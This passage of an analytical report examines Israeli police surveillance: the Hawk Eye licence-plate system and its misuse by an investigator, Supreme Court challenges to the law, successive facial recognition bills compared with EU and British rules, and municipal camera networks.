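Cohen also described a 2021 experiment in which researchers at the University of Haifa used virtual reality to expose people to terrorist attacks. The more serious the threat seemed to participants, the more they supported surveillance. He argued that public support at a dangerous moment is a weak basis for a permanent system, because fear can fade while the cameras remain. That caution is sensible, but people who feel safe may also underrate a threat.

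### Half a million uses in a year

The law requires an annual report to the National Security Committee. By mid-October 2026 the ministry had delivered only one, the report for 2024, which it submitted in March 2025. Its contents appear in IsraelInfo's *Следователь Лахав 433 использовал секретную систему слежения в личных целях* (2026) ("Lahav 433 investigator used a secret tracking system for personal purposes"), which summarises an investigation by Shomrim. More than 7,000 officers, about a quarter of the force, had access to Hawk Eye. They used it 516,000 times in 2024, or roughly 1,400 times a day.

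Almost 300,000 of those uses (58%) came under the heading of investigating patterns of offending. Lilach Meir-Wolf of the Public Defender's Office called this heading a dumping ground for uses that fit no specific purpose, and she may well be right. If most uses fall under the vaguest heading, the duty to record a purpose gives a supervisor very little information.

IsraelInfo also reported that only 6% of the cases in which the images served as evidence led to indictments, and cited this as a reason to doubt that the system is vital. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many cases from 2024 would not have reached an indictment by the time the ministry reported the following March, and finding a missing person does not lead to one. Still, the police would need a better measure of success to show that the archive justifies the loss of privacy.

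The police do have a practical argument against warrants, since judges could not seriously examine 1,400 requests a day. But a warrant rule could cover only searches of older records, or reconstructions of one person's movements over several weeks, and still let an officer check for a stolen car on the spot. The Knesset would need to know how many of the 516,000 uses such a rule would cover.

In October 2026 the ynet reporter Liran Tamari (2026) described a case of private use in *חוקר בלהב 433 השתמש בתוכנת מעקב רגישה כדי לסייע לאחותו* ("Lahav 433 investigator used sensitive tracking software to help his sister"). The sister of a senior investigator in Lahav 433, the police's national unit for serious crime, had asked him about the ownership of a car she wanted to buy. He looked up the car and passed her the results. He admitted the facts in a plea bargain, and a police disciplinary court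 convicted him of abusing his authority.

The prosecution argued that such conduct makes police databases look like an officer's private property. The accused officer told the court that the program was always open on his work computer, according to IsraelInfo. Two of his commanders spoke in his support, and one said the force had picked him from about 300 investigators for an especially sensitive inquiry. He received a severe reprimand and a one-month demotion, but kept his post.

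The harm here was small, and one case is little evidence of how common such searches are. But the investigator was an experienced officer with an excellent record, the kind of person role-based permission is supposed to give access to. He needed nobody's approval to search, so logs could only help to catch him afterwards.

### The law before the Supreme Court

The court dismissed ACRI's first petition by consent on 6 March 2024, because the new statute had given the police the authority they had lacked. From then on, the dispute was over whether the law was proportionate.

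The court did not decide that question in ACRI's second petition, filed in August 2024. After the committee approved the regulations, ACRI asked to amend its claims, but the judges dismissed the case on 14 November and told ACRI to raise its objections to the regulations with the authorities before suing again. ACRI filed a third petition (HCJ 5406-03-25) on 3 March 2025, again asking the court to strike down the law. The Knesset and the state filed preliminary responses that December.

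On 14 July 2026, after a hearing, a panel headed by the court's president, Isaac Amit, issued a conditional order, as Walla reported the same day. The state must explain why the law should not be repealed or amended on several points, which ACRI lists:

- the use of Hawk Eye to enforce restraining orders and entry bans;
- the inclusion of many misdemeanours;
- the use of the data for "pattern investigations";
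- the long storage of location records;
- searches without a judge's warrant;
- the lack of criteria for putting a car on a real-time alert list;
- the failure to publish the procedures that govern the system.

Much of this repeats what ACRI had asked of the committee three years earlier. The judges also moved the case to an expanded panel of seven, a sign that they consider it important.

An order of this kind does not show how the court will rule. But the listed points suggest that the judges are more interested in narrowing the system than in shutting it down, since all of these points except the storage of location records could change without affecting the archive. Even on storage, the court could shorten the period without ordering immediate deletion. The state's strongest argument is probably the need to solve serious crimes whose suspects are unknown at first, but that does little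 to justify keeping records for two years for use in misdemeanour cases.

Hawk Eye remains in operation while the case continues. The state has until 3 January 2027 to answer.

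## The facial recognition bill of 2023 and its successors

While the licence-plate bill went through the Knesset, the government put facial recognition into a separate bill. Justice Minister Yariv Levin and National Security Minister Itamar Ben Gvir introduced it in February 2023, and the Ministerial Committee for Legislation backed it that September. The bill was the only item at a special session the committee held during the Knesset's High Holidays recess, according to JNS's *Israeli government backs bill to use facial recognition tech*.

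### What the 2023 bill allowed

The bill dealt with "biometric photography systems", meaning cameras that identify people by bodily features such as the face. The police could use them to prevent or detect serious crime, to prevent serious harm to people or property, to find missing people, and to enforce orders barring someone from a public place.

A police officer would decide where to put the cameras. The officer would have to be satisfied that a camera would not harm anyone's privacy more than necessary, and would have to reconfirm each fixed camera once a year. The police could take portable cameras to events such as demonstrations if the same privacy condition was met, according to Haaretz's *Israeli government pushes bill for facial recognition surveillance cameras in public spaces*.

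If the system did not identify a face in real time, the police had to delete the biometric data within 72 hours. The drafters wanted those three days so that officers could still find a wanted person the system had missed through a malfunction, or otherwise achieve the camera's purpose. For passers-by, this is far better than the two years for which the police may keep a plate record, but it leaves enough time to search a demonstration after it is over. The police could add a face to the list on Tuesday and look for it in the data from Sunday's crowd. The bill also put nobody in charge of checking that the police had deleted the data, according to The Media Line's *Israeli Ministerial Committee Greenlights Facial Recognition Cameras in Public Spaces*.

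According to Haaretz, the army, the Shin Bet, prosecutors, the unit that investigates police officers and the Witness Protection Authority could also get the pictures. The justice minister could add more public bodies with the National Security Committee's approval. None of them would need a court order, according to JNS's *Israeli government backs police use of facial-recognition cameras*.

The police would report once a year to the Knesset and the Attorney General. Most other supervision would depend on regulations that the two ministers would write later. The bill separated faces from license plates, as critics of the earlier drafts had asked, but it did not adopt the Privacy Protection Authority's proposal that somebody outside the police should decide where cameras go.

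### The case for the cameras

The ministers presented the bill as a response to murder. More than 170 Arab citizens of Israel had died in violence between January and September 2023, and Ben Gvir had campaigned on being tough on crime. According to the explanatory notes, the cameras would let the police trace the identity and location of suspects. Ravia and Hammer reported that the Attorney General had approved the bill's constitutionality. Her approval carries some weight because she often opposed this government on constitutional questions, but the Supreme Court can still ask whether a law is proportionate, as it has done with Hawk Eye.

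Demand for better cameras also came from outside the right. In February 2025 the Knesset's Constitution Committee discussed technology against crime in Arab society. Mansour Abbas, the leader of the Arab party Ra'am, chaired most of the meeting. Thirty-eight Arab citizens had been killed since the start of the year, against 21 in the same period of 2024, according to figures quoted in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 567 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2025) ("Protocol no. 567 of the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee"). Abbas asked whether the government's lawyers were recommending smart cameras across Arab towns, under supervision. A Justice Ministry lawyer said yes, but that she did not mean biometric ones. Abbas replied that cameras that were not smart were no help.

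This complicates the warning that facial recognition would lead to over-policing of minorities. People in Arab towns may fear both that the police will watch them too closely and that they will fail to catch murderers.

Yoav Segalovitz of Yesh Atid supported giving the police more tools but doubted that a lack of technology explained the killings. He said that crime had fallen in 2022, although the police had lost their spyware by then, and that many murders came from family feuds rather than organised crime. Gilad Bahat, a legal adviser on police investigations and technology, answered that the loss of a tool takes time to show in the figures.

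They were arguing mainly about spyware, and the murder rate is a poor test of any single tool. A better test of facial recognition would be the number of unsolved murders in which detectives have a usable picture of a suspect but no name. The ministers could have published that figure without revealing camera locations. There is no sign that they did, so IDI's 2022 complaint about missing evidence still applied.

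### IDI's response

IDI does not appear to have published a separate opinion on the 2023 bill, and there is no known record of its researchers discussing it in the Knesset in 2023 or 2024. Its position comes from interviews that Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler gave in September 2023. She told Haaretz that fear of surveillance by smart cameras would stop people from acting freely and "from realizing their political rights".

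She gave her most detailed comments to Kabir at Calcalist, who described outside supervision under the bill as close to nil. She said the drafters had made some corrections but that several were laughable. As an example, she cited the rule on demonstrations, which allowed biometric photography only in a "defined public place". The bill did not define that phrase, so she thought the police could still use the cameras widely to suppress protests.

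She also objected to the police collecting information before they have a particular suspect, as intelligence agencies and armies do. She argued that this would change the police's relationship with citizens and, to a large extent, with politicians. Her objection was timely in 2023, when hundreds of thousands of Israelis were protesting against a government whose national security minister oversaw the police. But it would apply under any minister, because a record of who attended a protest is useful to whoever is in power.

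Other critics quoted by Kabir suggested more specific improvements to the bill. Michael Birnhack wanted approval from both the Attorney General and a court before the police used the cameras, and detailed reports every month rather than every year. Eran Toch, an engineering professor at Tel Aviv University, asked for a narrower definition of the crimes covered, a privacy commissioner, and a way for citizens to learn how the police had used their data. He also thought engineers could build privacy protections into an effective crime-fighting system.

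### A ban or strict conditions?

In her clearest statement, Shwartz Altshuler favoured a ban, telling The Media Line: "The damage of such a system is so big, it should be forbidden." She also said that nobody is good at self-restraint with so much information at their fingertips, which is a reason safeguards might fail. The Lahav 433 investigator who looked up a car for his sister is a small example of this lack of restraint.

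Other statements from IDI suggest that it might accept police use of facial recognition under strict conditions. In their 2022 opinion, Shwartz Altshuler and Cahane called that year's draft disproportionate and criticised the lack of preparatory work, which suggests that they thought better preparation could help. In Calcalist, Shwartz Altshuler said that democracies were moving away from *routine* police use of biometric cameras. That leaves room for exceptional use, such as a search for a kidnapped child. She also said that the system should be forbidden, but immediately added that it was all a matter of trade-offs.

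Yael Litmanovitz, another IDI researcher, told the Constitution Committee in February 2025 that the police undoubtedly needed more technological tools and that the Knesset and government were not treating the matter urgently enough. She wanted fair laws with built-in transparency, because otherwise the tools would lose legitimacy and stop being effective in the long run. Her remarks show that IDI has no general objection to police technology, but they do not retract the call for a ban, since she did not mention facial recognition.

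The two positions depend on different harms. Court orders, outside inspectors and short storage periods can reduce misuse by officers, and Shwartz Altshuler's remark about self-restraint supports having someone else restrain the police. These safeguards help much less if the main danger is that people avoid demonstrations because of the cameras. IDI has made both arguments. It probably wants a ban on everyday scanning of crowds and has not decided, or at least has not explained, which exceptions it would accept. This is a gap in its position, because legislators who want to allow a few uses cannot tell from IDI's statements which ones to permit.

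### Are democracies retreating?

Shwartz Altshuler told The Media Line that most developed countries had begun to backtrack on facial recognition. In Calcalist she cited American cities that forbid their police to use it, and said that the European Union's new AI law banned its live use by law enforcement outright.

This was a fair description of what the European Parliament had voted for in June 2023, but not of the law the EU adopted the following year. The final AI Act bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass its own law allowing this, and a court or an independent authority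 must approve each use in advance. In an urgent case the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

The European rules allow several of the purposes in the Israeli bill. The largest difference is that a police officer could approve a camera under the 2023 bill, while police in the EU need permission from outside the force. The EU exceptions also do not include the general enforcement of orders barring people from public places.

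In Britain, police in London and South Wales have used live facial recognition for years, and in August 2025 the government announced ten more camera vans for seven forces. Britain had no dedicated statute for the technology, and in December 2025 the government opened a consultation on one. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The Israeli bill would have left officers with much the same discretion.

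IDI's claim of a general retreat is therefore wrong for 2025 and 2026. Litmanovitz described Europe more accurately when she told the committee that police there use advanced tools and publish each use and its results. The European example still supports IDI's case against the 2023 bill, but as an argument for independent approval rather than a complete ban.

### The private bills of 2025

The government's bill stalled. Bahat told the Constitution Committee in February 2025 that the police had asked for biometric identification at least eight years earlier and that it was not advancing. The next month Zvika Fogel, of Ben Gvir's party, tabled two private bills. His general bill (P/5646/25) would allow facial recognition in public places across the country. The stadium bill (P/5660/25), which he tabled a week later with Limor Son Har Melech and Yitzhak Kroizer, would allow it only at organised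 sports events.

| | 2023 government bill | Fogel's general bill | Stadium bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purposes | Serious crime, serious harm, missing people, entry bans | The purposes of the 2024 plate law | Entry bans and violence at sports events |
| Portable cameras | Allowed, including at protests | No approval rules for them | No approval rules for them |
| Review of a fixed camera's placement | Every year | At least every three years | At least every three years |
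| Biometric data with no live match | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Expiry of the law | None reported | None | Two years after publication |

The general bill is broader than the 2023 one. According to its explanatory notes, it derives from the government bill of 2022 and targets felonies and any offence that might endanger a person, the public or the state. The police could add someone to a real-time alert list if specific information showed that this was necessary for one of the permitted purposes. The person would not have to be a suspect, which makes sense for a missing child but gives little protection to a protest organiser.

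Some of the controls are tighter on paper. The police would need one approval to install a camera and another to operate it, for up to three months at a time. After a year in total, however, an authorised officer could keep extending the period by three months, with no final limit. No clause requires a judge's approval. Anyone who unlawfully disclosed or used the data would face up to three years in prison.

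Fogel's bill also responds to the complaint about bias. The police could not use a new type of system until ministers had made regulations for it, and these would have to cover how reliably it recognises people "from all populations". The state's commissioner for biometric applications would give an opinion on the system's reliability and security. The police would report how many of the people on the alert lists the cameras had identified, which would help show whether the system worked. But their report on which areas had cameras would be secret, so the public could not check whether the police were concentrating cameras in Arab towns.

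The 72-hour limit also covers only biometric data that the police identify after the fact. The plate law's storage rules, with their two-year maximum, would apply to other information from the system. If that includes ordinary footage, deleting a face template would protect people much less than the deadline suggests, because the police could make another template from the footage. The bill would still subject such later use to a 1996 law on body searches and identification.

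The stadium bill has a much stronger case. A court or the police may already have banned a violent fan, the fan must pass through a gate, and the list of banned fans is short. A two-year trial could also supply the evidence that IDI found missing in 2022. But the bill permits using the cameras for "preventing violence" as well as checking that list, and the police could search the crowd afterwards. A version that deleted every unmatched face at the gate would keep most of the benefit.

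Katrin Shitrit's bill (P/5773/25), also from 2025, has the same title and opening definitions as the stadium bill. None of these bills had become law by February 2026, when Shomrim reported that no statute yet governed police facial recognition. Ettinger (2026) reported in *Coalition races to pass flagship bills before Knesset term ends* that in July the Knesset was two weeks from its election recess and the coalition was concentrating on judicial, military draft, kosher and media legislation. There is no sign that any of the facial recognition bills passed a first reading. If none did, they lapsed with the outgoing Knesset at the 2026 election, and supporters would have to start again.

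### The cameras the police already have

Meanwhile, the police kept building their camera network. By the end of 2024 it had 6,641 cameras and the police planned to add 5,000 more, according to court documents that Shomrim obtained. The police's technology division had joined 26 networks into one. About 2,500 of the cameras were in Jerusalem and 500 elsewhere, and most of the rest seem to belong to local authorities.

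The expansion was understandable, because commanders could not see the Sderot police station's security cameras from outside when Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023. The police then decided to connect the cameras at all their stations to one system and issued a tender for the equipment. Competing suppliers or other opponents challenged the tender in court, which made the figures public.

But the tender went well beyond watching police stations remotely. In it, the police asked for cameras that could recognise at least 30 people in one image and support "facial recognition and registration", with lists of permitted and wanted faces. They also wrote that they preferred their existing system partly because it worked with hundreds of other applications, including facial recognition. When Shomrim asked about this, the police said they do not comment on operational methods.

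The documents show that the police wanted the capability, but not that they have activated it. Many modern cameras include facial recognition features, and buying such cameras now may be cheaper than replacing others later. Still, having thousands of cameras ready for facial recognition would put pressure on the next Knesset to authorise it, as years of using Hawk Eye did for plate reading.

Municipal cameras raise a more immediate legal problem. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Operation of Surveillance Cameras by Local Authorities in Public Spaces* (2024) reports that by June 2023 about 40 local authorities had given the police a constant live connection to their cameras. The ministries, police and local government federation had not agreed on any conditions for its use. Jerusalem went from 80 public cameras in 2011 to 3,800 in 2024. No public body knew how many public cameras there were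 nationally or what they could do.

The Comptroller examined five local authorities in detail. Together they had installed 105 plate-reading cameras without explicit legal authority, and none had held a public hearing before putting up surveillance cameras. Between 25 and 45 per cent of the sampled cameras could zoom in on private areas such as homes and balconies. None of the five used software to monitor its camera operators. The auditors tested one authority's network and found 11 security weaknesses, two of them critical.

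They also found reasons to doubt that the cameras were in the right places. Haifa had none on Histadrut Boulevard, its worst street for crime, with about 570 offences in 2022. In the Comptroller's survey, 80 per cent of residents thought local authorities should install cameras in public places, but 48 per cent did not know there were any. The public may well want cameras while knowing little about how the authorities run them. The Comptroller advised the Justice Ministry to consider legislation and urged the ministries, police and local government federation to settle the terms of police access.

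In September 2026 a Tel Aviv magistrate, Shamai Becker, ruled on a case that began with one of these live feeds. An officer watching municipal cameras saw Komil Davidov behaving suspiciously, and police searched him and found packets of heroin and cocaine and a large sum of money. Becker convicted him of drug dealing but held that no law allowed the police to monitor passers-by in this way. He said he would take the breach into account in sentencing, IsraelInfo reported.

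The case shows what live cameras can do, since without the feed the officer might never have noticed Davidov. A magistrate's ruling does not bind other courts, and a higher court may disagree. But if the police need a statute even when an officer is only watching a screen, they plainly need one before they use software to identify the people on it.
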